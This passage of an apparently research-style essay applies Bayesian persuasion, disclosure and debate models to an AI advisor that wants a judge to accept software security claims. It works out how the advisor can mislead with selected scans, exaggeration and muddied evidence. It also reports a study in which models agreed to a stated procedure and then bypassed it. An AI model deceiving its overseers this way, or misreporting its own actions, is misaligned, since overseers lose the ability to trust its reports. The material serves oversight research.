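which reaches 50% when p = 2/3. At a base rate of 30% the posterior is about 18%, so the judge rejects silence and accepts only the 15% of programs that come with a proof. Half of the secure programs lose out. At 70% the posterior is 54%, so the judge accepts silence, and every flawed program gets through.

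More generally, if proofs exist for a share r of true claims, a judge with threshold t accepts silence when the base rate p is at least t/(1 − r(1 − t)). With no proofs, this equals t, as in cheap talk. With a threshold of 50% and proofs for 90% of true claims, the judge accepts silence only if the base rate is at least 91%.

The table gives the acceptance rates that follow from these calculations, with a calibrated judge and a threshold of 50%.

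| What the advisor can do | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a reporting policy | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Only assert | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Prove every true claim | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Prove half of the true claims | 15% | 30% | 100% |

The last two rows assume that the advisor shows a proof even when staying silent would work equally well. Fréchette and colleagues make a similar assumption. Without it, an advisor could stay silent about everything whenever the base rate is 50% or more, and a judge who expected this would accept everything.

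People do not fully infer from silence that the withheld information is unfavourable. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. In their review of such experiments, Fréchette and colleagues attribute the withholding to receivers not being skeptical enough about silence.

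In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has limited attention and can take in only k of the salesman's N observations. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer is not fooled, but it doesn't learn what the other observations are. A judge who reads a short summary of a long audit is in a similar position.

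### How much commitment is enough

Fréchette and colleagues fit all these cases into one model. The sender announces a policy, learns the truth, and may then secretly choose a different message. The announced policy determines the message with probability ρ, and otherwise the secret choice does. Their formulas give two cut-offs for the running example.

With bare assertions, the judge learns nothing useful unless the announced policy binds at least 57% of the time. At or above that threshold, the advisor gets the full 60% acceptance rate. At exactly 57%, it announces a policy of complete honesty and passes off three in seven flawed programs as secure solely by breaching that policy. If the policy binds more often, the advisor announces a laxer one and passes off the same share of flawed programs.

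When the advisor has provable evidence, the ability to commit to a disclosure policy makes it less informative. It discloses everything until the policy binds 70% of the time. Beyond that, it can commit to withholding proofs for secure programs, so the judge becomes willing to accept programs without proof, including some flawed ones. The acceptance rate jumps from 30% to 51% at the cut-off and rises to 60% under full commitment.

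The students in their experiment responded in the predicted directions. Fréchette and colleagues measured informativeness as the correlation between the truth and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. When the announced policy was binding 80% of the time, the correlation for senders who could only assert was 0.43 under the announced policies and 0.02 under the secret revisions, compared with 0.83 and 0.99 for senders with verifiable messages. Under full commitment, the theory predicts no difference between the two kinds of message, but senders with verifiable messages revealed more. This is a practical reason to make reports hard to falsify.

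### Which rule fits a trained model

Researchers disagree about how to classify an AI advisor. Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat its advice as cheap talk, because a language model writes its advice after seeing the facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through the prosecutor's numbers and concludes instead that a system optimised to produce a particular decision will prefer a noisy report to an honest one if it can commit to a reporting policy.

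Both can be right about different deployments. A model with fixed weights has a fixed policy, meaning the same input always gives the same distribution of outputs. A judge who has seen its reports on thousands of programs, and later learned which programs had flaws, knows how often "secure" turned out to be true. This is close to the knowledge that the commitment model assumes. In a one-off deployment, or just after the developer replaces the model, the judge has no such record, so cheap talk is the better description. The 57% cut-off suggests that the record need not be perfect.

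Even when the advisor's policy is known, training determines what that policy is. If the judge's reactions never change during training, the advisor is rewarded for each false claim the judge accepts and never penalised for losing credibility, so training favours asserting "secure" every time. It would favour the prosecutor's mixture of candour and deceit only if the judge grew more suspicious during training and the advisor's reward reflected this. Frozen weights alone are therefore not enough to predict the 60% figure.

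*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that, apart from special cases, an advisor whose preferences don't depend on the truth benefits from commitment exactly when its best committed policy randomizes. The policy of selected scans randomizes, since it shows clean scans for only some of the flawed programs.

A judge who wants to rely on an advisor's reporting policy needs logs of what the advisor did, because the advisor's own promise is a poor substitute. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked AI systems to follow a stated procedure, such as opening each of fifty files individually, and compared their replies with logs of their actions. Under default instructions, none of the six models tested followed the procedure in any session. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, agreed to it all ten times and bypassed it each time. Nine people who read only the text failed to identify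 any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Shin attributes the gap between replies and actions to training that rewards text without observing behaviour.

### When the advisor chooses the tests

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) shows that a judge is not necessarily safe from an advisor that can neither forge evidence nor commit. Arguments from unravelling, which imply that the judge is safe, fail when the advisor also designs the tests. In the paper's model, the sender privately runs some number of experiments and chooses which results to disclose. The receiver sees genuine results but doesn't know how many others there were. If the sender can always run at least one experiment and cares only about the receiver's action, there is an equilibrium in which it does as well as with full commitment.

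In the running example, suppose the advisor is equally likely to be able to run one scan or three, and the judge cannot tell which. The advisor picks a scan that always passes secure programs and passes a flawed one 26% of the time. The advisor shows a clean result if there is one and a bad result otherwise. A flawed program gets at least one clean result 26% of the time with one scan and 60% of the time with three, for an average of 43%, or three in seven. That is the same proportion as under the prosecutor's policy, so the judge accepts 60% of the programs.

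Taken at face value, a clean result from that scan would justify a posterior of 62%. Because the judge suspects the advisor may have discarded other results, it lowers its posterior to 50%, but still accepts. The advisor cannot do better by showing something else, because the judge treats any unexpected disclosure as a bad sign and rejects.

The result depends on how often the advisor has no evidence. Silence must lead to rejection, or advisors with bad results would stay silent. But the best policy under commitment never rejects a secure program, and an advisor with a secure program but no scan can only stay silent. In this example, Arieli and Stewart's condition therefore requires the advisor always to have evidence. If evidence were missing for 5% of programs, the acceptance rate would fall only from 60% to 57%, which would give the judge little reassurance.

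Commitment therefore matters less than it first appears for an AI system that tests its own code. If the judge only checks that each reported test result is genuine, the system keeps its whole gain. To reduce that gain, the judge has to choose the tests or see all of the results. Arieli and Stewart also cite work showing that, under some conditions, a sender limited to cheap talk can come close to the commitment payoff if it has a reputation to protect.

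### Penalties for lying and for deceiving

A developer can also punish an advisor for what it reports. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) compares penalties for false statements with penalties for creating false beliefs. The sender has a private signal about some quantity and wants the receiver's estimate of that quantity to be high. The available language describes the signal imperfectly, so even the literally correct report contains some error. The lying penalty grows with the distance between the actual report and the literally correct one, while the deception penalty grows with the gap between the receiver's resulting belief and the sender's own.

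The two penalties work against each other. A higher lying penalty reduces exaggeration, but it also ties the sender to the literal wording, errors included, so the receiver learns less. A higher deception penalty makes the sender filter out those errors. The receiver then trusts the report more, which tempts the sender to exaggerate more, but by a predictable amount that the receiver can subtract. When the two penalties are separate, Bertomeu and Cheynel recommend a very high deception penalty with some tolerance for literal untruth, to achieve nearly full revelation with the least loss to the sender. They find that adding a penalty on messages that are both untrue and deceptive can do better still.

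In their formulas, let the quantity, the noise in the sender's signal and the error in the language each have a variance of 1. With lying penalties alone, however large, the receiver's uncertainty about the quantity has a variance of 0.67. As the deception penalty grows, that variance falls towards 0.50, the same as the sender's own.

This improvement depends on the enforcer eventually learning something about the truth. Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider an enforcer that sees only the report and the literally correct statement. It cannot tell a deliberate slant from an error in the language, so the sender has no reason to filter the errors out. In every equilibrium of the linear kind they study, the deception penalty has no effect, so the receiver learns only as much as it would under lying penalties alone.

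The accept-or-reject case has a simpler version of the same problem. If an audit exposes a false claim with probability a, a fine deters the claim only if a times the fine is at least the reward for acceptance. At a = 0, no fine is large enough. Penalties can therefore work for security flaws that surface after release, but they are weakest for claims that nobody can check even later, which are the claims that made an advisor necessary.

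### A judge who takes advice at face value

So far the judge has always allowed for the advisor's motives. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who ignores those motives and treats a recommendation as an honest but noisy measurement. The person averages it with a prior estimate, using weights that reflect trust. The advisor knows the weights and wants the final estimate to match a target.

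If the prior mean is 0, the target is 1 and the two weights are equal, the advisor reports 2, and the average is 1. If the person gives the advisor only a quarter of the weight that the prior gets, the advisor reports 5, and the weighted average is again 1. Mechanically giving the advisor less weight doesn't help, because the advisor exaggerates more. But the advisor has to know the prior, since the required exaggeration depends on the distance between the prior and the target.

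The advisor's job is harder when it can't tell whether the person will consult a second source. Suppose there is an even chance that the person also asks another AI, which recommends 0 and gets the same weight as the advisor. The advisor's best report is then about 2.31. The final estimate is 1.15 if the person doesn't ask and 0.77 if they do, so the advisor misses its target either way. If the person always asked, the advisor could compensate exactly.

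For accept-or-reject decisions, a face-value judge can be far worse off than a Bayesian one. Suppose the judge believes the advisor's assertions are right 70% of the time, for secure and flawed programs alike. The judge then assigns an assertion of "secure" a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, which is just enough to raise a prior of 30% to 50%. The advisor asserts "secure" every time and gets every program accepted, including the 70 in each hundred that are flawed. The ceiling of p/t doesn't apply because this judge's posteriors don't average to its prior.

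The language models that added their bias, b, to the true number would mislead only a judge who takes the number literally. That judge's estimate would be too high by exactly b, while a judge who knows the bias would subtract it and recover the true number.

### Objections to using the model for AI

In *Bayesian Persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2022), a question on the forum LessWrong, the economist Karthik Tadepalli asked whether Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could help with learning from persuasive AI. Charlie Steiner replied that an AI's moves might make the judge stop updating by Bayes' rule. The face-value judge shows how serious this is. When judges don't follow Bayes' rule, p/t doesn't reliably limit or predict how often they accept. They may accept much more often or, if they respond weakly to evidence, somewhat less. Even so, the result that an advisor gains against a judge who makes no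 mistakes still holds.

Eric Neyman objected that the model needs a list of possible states of the world, which would usually be practically impossible to write. The objection is strong for open-ended advice, where the advisor may raise possibilities the judge never considered, but weaker for a single claim, which needs only two states, true and false. Yachbes and Tardos handle a longer list of yes-or-no questions by treating each possible combination of answers as a state. A judge that can fix the question before the advisor speaks can therefore use the theory.

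Neyman also pointed out that developers choose the AI's reward, so they could penalise it heavily for refusing to reveal the state. He thought it would be harder to get the AI to reveal the state truthfully, a problem Bayesian persuasion assumes away. Milgrom's caveat applies to the penalty for refusing, because developers can punish withholding only if they can tell that the advisor knows more. The models of cheap talk and deception penalties address truthfulness, and they suggest that the choice of reward helps most where someone will eventually find out whether the claim was true.

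## Adding an opposing debater

In the running example, the advisor's policy of selected scans gets 30 flawed programs in every hundred past a judge whose prior is correct. Suppose a second AI system is added as an opponent. It also knows which programs have flaws, can prove it, and earns a reward for each rejection, so it would prove the flaw in all 30. The advisor and the opponent are now debaters with opposite aims, and in this ideal case the judge's prior has no effect on its verdicts. But the ideal case requires a lot of both the opponent and the judge, and the prior matters again when either fails to meet those requirements.

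### Why the prior can drop out

Suppose some secure programs and some flawed ones look alike to the judge. If the judge's posterior for the group is at or above the threshold, it accepts them all, and the opponent would do better by proving which ones are flawed. If the posterior is below the threshold, the judge rejects them all, and the advisor would do better by proving which ones are secure. In either case, the other debater cannot undo the revelation, so the debaters keep revealing information until no group contains both secure and flawed programs.

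The judge's prior determines which debater must provide proof. If 30% of programs are secure, the advisor must prove that a program is secure. If 70% are secure, the opponent must prove that it is flawed. In both cases, the judge accepts every secure program and rejects every flawed one.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, prove a general version. Several senders choose tests at the same time and then report results that the receiver can verify. Each sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it, so no outcome is stable if some sender would prefer a more informative one. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium exactly when, at every posterior it produces, each sender's payoff lies on that sender's concave closure, as defined in the one-advisor case.

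The advisor's payoff steps up at the threshold and equals its closure at a posterior of 0 and at every posterior from the threshold upwards. The opponent's payoff steps down at the threshold and equals its closure at every posterior below the threshold and at 1. Both payoffs equal their closures only at 0 and 1, so the judge ends up certain about every program.

In this proof, a debater can aim its tests very precisely, for example by rescanning only the programs that passed the other side's scan. The same economists show in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) that the effect of adding senders is ambiguous in general and depends on which tests are available to them. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) study debaters whose test results are independent of each other given the truth. They still find full revelation in every equilibrium, at any prior, when there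 are two possible states and the debaters are opposed and care about the verdict.

Suppose the opponent in the running example uses a noisy scan that raises an alarm for 80% of flawed programs and 20% of secure ones. The advisor can respond with a scan that passes every secure program and 3 in 28 of the flawed ones. If a program passes the advisor's scan but sets off the opponent's alarm, the judge still believes it is 50% likely to be secure, which is just enough to accept it. The judge therefore accepts every program that passes, which is 37.5% of all programs, compared with 30% under full disclosure. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent would have done better to reveal everything. The advisor can gain in the same way whenever the opponent's policy leaves the judge in doubt.

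If the debaters' payoffs are only close to zero-sum, every equilibrium is still close to full revelation. But the result does not hold when very few tests are available. In that case, Ravindran and Cui find that adding an opposed sender can even reduce what the judge learns.

### An opponent who can only muddy the evidence

In the debates discussed so far, evidence stays revealed once a debater has shown it. *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) compares this with a debate in which the second speaker can obscure it. An accuser first chooses a policy for reporting on some uncertain quantity, and a respondent then reacts to it. In a constructive debate, the respondent can only add information. In a toxic debate, the respondent can only garble the accuser's message, and the public sees only the garbled version. When the speakers' interests are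 directly opposed, the public learns everything in the constructive debate and nothing in the toxic one.

If the first speaker discloses more to compensate, the second speaker blurs more. In the running example, an opponent with this power would make the clean scans and the bad ones indistinguishable, and a judge with a prior of 30% would reject every program. At 70% the judge would accept every program, because the advisor would have no reason to say anything and the opponent would have nothing to blur. Both of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's results hold for any prior, but after a toxic debate the judge has to decide based on the prior alone.

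Toxic debates also reveal nothing when both speakers are risk averse, so the result is not limited to strictly opposed rewards. A constructive debate between the same speakers would normally reveal some information.

A judge who can still consult the first speaker's evidence cannot lose it in this way, which is a good reason to keep verified quotations and raw test logs in front of the judge throughout a debate. Whether this works in practice depends on the judge's patience, because a judge who loses track of a sound proof among forty objections is in much the same position as the public in the model.

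### Claims nobody can check

If the judge can't verify anything, debate is cheap talk with two speakers. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) analyses debaters who argue for opposite answers and care only about the verdict. This game always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information, so in the worst case the judge's error rate stays at its starting value, which is 30% for a calibrated judge in the running example.

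Chen and colleagues describe this as a worst case because some experiments have found that competitive debate helps judges. But no better equilibrium exists if both debaters know the truth, every message is available whether the program is secure or flawed, and the judge has no other evidence. The debaters' options and rewards then don't depend on the truth, so they play the same zero-sum game in both cases. A zero-sum game has a single value, so the judge accepts secure and flawed programs equally often, however it responds to the messages. Debate can improve on this only if truth makes some arguments easier to produce or harder to refute, as it does when software verifies the debaters' quotations.

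As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose collaborative debate, in which each debater is rewarded for the information its messages add about the right answer. They prove that this does at least as well as competition, but the proof compares the best equilibrium of the collaborative game with the worst equilibrium of the competitive one. The result also assumes debaters that try to inform the judge, and a developer who could measure and reward that would already have solved much of the problem.

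### A judge with room for only a few facts

Evidence can be genuine and permanent and still be more than a judge has time for. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this limit with a model they call *feature debate*. A world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function of those features, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know the whole world, and the game goes as follows:

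1. Each debater proposes an answer.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N facts.
3. The judge updates on those facts and computes its expected value for the answer.
4. Each debater loses reward in proportion to the distance between its own answer and the judge's estimate, and gains in proportion to the other's distance.

The debaters never lie about a feature, because the other side would point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with the correct probability distribution over worlds and updates correctly on each fact, but ignores the possibility that a debater chose the fact strategically.

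If the answer depends on N features or fewer, debate leads to the truth, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With one more relevant feature, this is no longer guaranteed. The error can be as large as possible in the worst world, and for some questions it averages one half.

Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of problematic question. The first kind is unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. The second is unstable. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, the last unrevealed feature can always flip the answer. The judge then stays at 50% or, if it expects most features to be 0, swings confidently from one answer to the other. In the third kind, a dishonest debater stalls by revealing a fact that looks damning, which the honest side needs a round or more to explain away.

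A claim that a program has no security flaw is unfair in this sense. Suppose a program is secure only if ten components are all sound, each component is equally likely to be sound independently of the others, and 30% of programs are secure. A judge who takes each fact at face value is 49% sure that the program is secure after seeing four sound components and 55% sure after five. If the judge has time for only four facts from each side, it rejects every secure program, even when the opponent presents only irrelevant facts. With a prior of 45%, the judge would need to see just two sound components to accept the claim. The judge could avoid this problem by asking why the opponent had not shown it a flawed component, but a judge in a feature debate does not draw conclusions from what a debater leaves out.

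The prior's effect is easiest to see when the features are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each debater then reveals its N strongest pieces, and the judge multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratios of all the revealed pieces to get its final odds. A judge who starts at 45% when the base rate is 30% ends with odds about 1.9 times too high, whatever the debaters say. Longer debates do not shrink that factor and help only by producing evidence strong enough to make it unimportant.

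Debate does better on questions in which later features matter less and less. If the answer can vary by at most L, and the i-th feature can change it by at most L/2^i, then a debate that reveals features one binary digit at a time has an error of at most L divided by 2 to the power √N after N rounds, with √N rounded down. After nine rounds, the error is at most L/8. As a practical warning sign, Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes their rewards a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. They propose modelling a judge with a biased prior as future work, noting that their worst cases might become normal with such a judge.

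### An opponent who misses some falsehoods

Real opponents will overlook flaws, so suppose the opponent conclusively exposes a false claim with probability d and never objects to a true one. The judge knows d and the advisor's reporting policy, and it accepts a claim if the advisor's evidence looks good and the opponent has exposed nothing. The results below come from adding this opponent to the one-advisor model.

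Let m be the share of false claims that the advisor supports with misleading evidence. The false claims that get past the opponent make up (1 − p)m(1 − d) of all cases, alongside the true claims, which make up p. The judge accepts them together as long as its posterior is at least t, which requires

(1 − p)m(1 − d) ≤ p(1 − t)/t.

The right-hand side doesn't contain d, and it equals the number of wrong acceptances the advisor could get with no opponent. When the opponent improves, the advisor raises m until wrong acceptances reach that limit again. It can do this because the judge is reassured when the opponent stays silent, and more so when the opponent is better.

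The table gives the results for 100 programs with p = 0.3 and t = 0.5.

| Chance of exposure (d) | Flawed programs with misleading evidence | Exposed | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 57% (4/7) | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| 90% | 70 | 63 | 7 |

Wrong acceptances stay at 30% of all cases until d passes 4/7. At that point the advisor is already misleading the judge about every flawed program and has no way left to compensate. The general cut-off is

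d = 1 − p(1 − t)/((1 − p)t).

In this example, the judge is right 70% of the time with or without an opponent that catches half of all falsehoods, even though a log of the falsehoods it caught would look impressive.

The cut-off is high when the judge is hard to convince relative to its prior. It is 89% at a base rate of 10% and a threshold of 50%, and also at a base rate of 30% and a threshold of 80%. When the base rate is at or above the threshold, there is no cut-off, because the advisor already gets every false claim accepted and each exposure means one fewer is accepted. Even a weak opponent therefore reduces the judge's errors on balanced test sets, where p and t are both 50%, but the same opponent might achieve nothing on claims that are usually false.

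Starting out too trusting does less harm as the opponent improves. With no opponent, a judge who starts at 45% wrongly accepts 57 of every 100 programs, compared with 30 for a calibrated judge. With an opponent that exposes half of the false claims, the first judge wrongly accepts 35 and the calibrated judge 30. When the opponent exposes at least 4/7 of the false claims, both judges wrongly accept the same number.

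A judge can also go wrong by overrating the opponent. Suppose a calibrated judge believes the opponent exposes 80% of false claims when it exposes only 50%. The judge will trust every claim the opponent doesn't expose, so the advisor can mislead it about all 70 flawed programs. The judge then wrongly accepts 35 of them, five more errors than the 30 it would have made by rejecting every program without hearing the debate.

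### Penalties for exposed claims

In this example, an advisor caught misleading the judge loses only an acceptance it would not have received by being honest. The same is true of any debate that rewards only winning. A developer can change this by penalizing the advisor by an amount F for each exposed claim, where F is measured in units of the reward for an acceptance.

As with the fine for audited claims, the penalty has to outweigh what the advisor expects to gain. Exposure here also costs the advisor the acceptance, so misleading stops paying when

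F > (1 − d)/d.

This condition does not depend on the base rate or the judge's prior, so the penalty works whatever the judge believes at the start. The penalty must also cover flaws that the advisor knew about but did not disclose. Otherwise, an advisor facing a judge who accepts by default could avoid it by saying nothing. If the opponent exposes half of all false claims, any penalty worth more than one acceptance is enough. The penalty must be worth more than nine acceptances if the opponent exposes one false claim in ten, and more than 99 if it exposes one in a hundred.

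Mistaken exposures limit how large the penalty can be. If the opponent also discredits a true claim with probability e, an honest advisor earns (1 − e) − eF for each true claim it defends. Above F = (1 − e)/e, it does better by not defending true claims either. A penalty can deter false claims without deterring true ones only if d is greater than e. With d = 50% and e = 10%, any penalty between 1 and 9 works. With d = 10% and e = 5%, the penalty has to lie between 9 and 19, a proportionally narrower range, and at F = 10 an honest advisor loses more than half of its reward to mistakes. The judge also rejects a share e of the true claims.

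If the penalty works completely, the advisor no longer misleads, so every remaining exposure is a mistake, and a judge who knew this would want to ignore them all. If the developer then stopped applying the penalty, the advisor would gain from misleading again, so the developer has to commit to the penalty in advance. The opponent gains from rejections, which gives it a reason to fabricate exposures. Giving it the penalty as a bounty would strengthen that incentive, so the judge needs exposures it can check.

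### Protocols that give the judge small questions

Designers of debate protocols have tried to avoid the influence of the judge's prior beliefs by never asking it to weigh a whole case. In recursive debate, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to attack. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle directly.

The main obstacle is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, so they know one subclaim is false. But neither can factor the number to find out which one, so the honest debater cannot point to the error.

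*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the honest side's job. The prover still splits the claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for them. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and it earns a reward only if it is right. If one of q subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 1/q probability of being false. The prover cannot find a probability that is far off, so it earns almost nothing. A human answers a question only in the last round.

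This moves the calibration problem from the judge to the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always produce probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation. That multiple grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so each step must contain few subclaims. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it may not hold for a particular one.

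An honest prover is certain to do well only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, and unstable if 50 out of 99 do. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because the original theorem contained an error.

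*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The second debater computes a score s for how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If s is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

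If the first debater's claim is false, the random choice picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/s. After k levels, a person answers the remaining question, so each run catches a lie with probability at least 1/s^k. When two-thirds of the studies agree, s is 4. With three levels, each run then catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, and about 190 runs are enough to catch it with 95% probability. If each level has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 970,000 answers. Each debater does best by answering every individual question honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can work with substantially fewer human answers.

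Security claims score badly on this measure. The claim "All ten components are sound" is false if even one component is unsound, so its score is 10, and random sampling is no better than checking the components one by one.

Both protocols assume that the human answers the final small question correctly. The judge needs no prior because it weighs no evidence, but this assumption is reasonable only if the small questions are easy. If the judge got 1% of them wrong at random and rejected any claim that lost a single run, it would reject an honest debater's claim about 85% of the time in a series of 190 runs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) also show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine what else the judge comes to believe.

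### Rules for choosing a winner

Sometimes both sides have genuine evidence, but the judge can check only a little of it. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, describe a politician who asks two economists whether minimum wage rises have coincided with higher or lower productivity. One economist can point to 32 supporting cases and the other to 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Since both can supply four, the politician can't tell from the cases alone which economist has more support.

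The politician can instead announce an arbitrary preference, such as favouring countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. If the economists don't know each other's cases, the judge can publish a random ranking of all possible arguments and pick whoever plays the higher-ranked one as the winner. If each economist plays one case, the one with 32 to choose from wins 80% of the time. The error rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the right side's advantage in available arguments, and it can fall much faster when the debaters know each other's options.

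These rules assume that the judge knows the possible scenarios and their probabilities, and that it publicly commits to the rule. In the example, either economist is equally likely to have more cases. If the chances were unequal, the judge could not decide from the winner alone. Winning under the random ranking has a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise a prior of 30% to 63% but a prior of 10% only to 31%. At a threshold of 50%, the judge should accept the winning claim in the first case and reject it in the second.

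### Advisors with different misalignments

The debaters do not have to be exact opposites. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who can consult several AI systems, each with its own goals. Its main condition is that some weighted combination of the systems' goals comes close to the user's. In its example, several medical models share the goal of helping patients recover, but each also favours one company's drugs. If every company has a model, the biases cancel out in the average, even though no single model is trustworthy.

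Each developer first commits to a rule for how its model will converse, and the user knows these rules. Under the combination condition, Collina and colleagues prove three results about how well the user does in equilibrium:

- If a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best action, the user also finds that action by talking to the misaligned ones.
- A less rational user, who reports its current estimates honestly and chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best, still does nearly as well as with an aligned model, provided an aligned model could teach it roughly how good each action is.
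- If the user evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one, it does nearly as well as with an aligned model, with no further assumption about how information is distributed.

The researchers tested the combination condition by having a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios in place of a human. Up to 100 rewordings of its prompt served as the misaligned models. The best weighted combination of their ratings matched the original ratings much more closely than any single model's did. The same pattern held for film ratings and for real people's answers to opinion polls. These tests support the condition, but they do not show that deployed models would compete as the theorems describe.

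An advisor rewarded only for acceptances and an opponent rewarded only for rejections do not meet the condition, because no weighted combination of their rewards depends on whether the claim is true, as the reward of a judge who wants correct verdicts does. If both debaters were also rewarded for correct verdicts, and their biases towards acceptance and rejection were equally strong, the average of their rewards would match the judge's goal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since purely opposed debaters reveal everything in Ravindran and Cui's model without meeting it.

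The user in this model shares a correct prior with the AI systems, as the judge does in most of the models above. The last of the three results relies less on the user's reasoning during a conversation, but to compare the AI systems, the user must know how good its decisions were with each.

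## Measuring a judge's starting belief

In the running example, a judge that starts at 45% instead of the correct 30% wrongly accepts 27 more programs in every hundred. A developer can find out which kind of judge it has in four steps:

1. Before the judge sees any argument, ask how likely the claim is to be true.
2. Sort the claims into classes, such as programs written in one language, and compare the judge's average answer in each class with the share of claims that are true.
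3. Show the judge evidence of known strength, such as a scan with measured error rates, and ask again.
4. Work out how much weight the judge gives to its prior and how much to the evidence.

The comparison in step 2 needs claims whose truth is already known, perhaps from a slow and expensive audit. If 30 of 100 audited programs are secure, the margin of error on the base rate is about nine percentage points either way. With 1,000 programs, it is about three.

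Averaging the judge's starting belief over all the claims can hide large errors. Suppose 10% of the programs in one class are secure and 50% in another, and the judge starts by giving every program a 30% chance of being secure. If the classes are the same size, the judge's average is exactly right. But in the 10% class, a strategic advisor (one that picks the reporting policy that gets the most acceptances) can get the judge to accept 39 flawed programs out of every 100 in the class. If the judge knew the base rate for that class, the advisor could get only 10 flawed programs accepted.

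### Grether's two weights

For steps 3 and 4, researchers often use a formula that the economist David Grether published in 1980. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* gives it in a general form. For a single claim it is

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

If both weights equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. A judge with α between 0 and 1 gives its prior too little weight, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*, and one with α above 1 gives it too much. In the same way, a judge with β below 1 reacts too weakly to evidence and one with β above 1 reacts too strongly. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

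log posterior odds = α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio

An ordinary regression on a judge's answers then gives both weights, as long as the priors and the strength of the evidence vary enough.

Two answers are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose a scan passes 80% of secure programs and 20% of flawed ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a fail has one of 1/4. We tell the judge that 30% of programs are secure. By Bayes' rule, it should then say 63% after a pass and 10% after a fail. Suppose it says 76% and 16% instead. Multiplying the two posterior odds cancels out the evidence and leaves only the effect of the prior, giving an α of about 0.3, which means the judge mostly ignored the base rate. Dividing one by the other cancels out the prior and gives a β of about 1, which means it read the scan correctly.

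If α is 0.304, for example, the prior odds of 3/7 become (3/7)^0.304, or about 0.77, so the judge acts as if it had started near 44%. It accepts evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.29, when it should require 7/3. The advisor can therefore show a clean scan for 77% of the flawed programs, which is 54 of the 70, along with all 30 secure ones. The acceptance rate rises from 60% to about 84%. Even with the correct base rate, the judge is right only 46% of the time, compared with 70% for a Bayesian judge.

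The table gives the same calculation for other base rates, with a threshold of 50%.

| Base rate the judge is told | Where it acts as if it started | Acceptance rate if α = 1 | Acceptance rate if α = 0.304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 44% | 60% | 84% |
| 45% | 48% | 90% | 97% |

Base-rate neglect pulls every prior towards 50%, so it harms the judge most when true claims are rare and can protect it when they are common. At a base rate of 90% and a threshold of 80%, a Bayesian judge accepts every claim without seeing evidence. A judge with α = 0.304 acts as if its prior were 66%, so it asks for evidence, and the advisor gets slightly less than half of the false claims accepted.

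Reacting weakly to evidence also protects a judge that starts below the threshold. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the judge in the running example requires a likelihood ratio of 5.4, and the advisor's acceptance rate falls from 60% to 43%.

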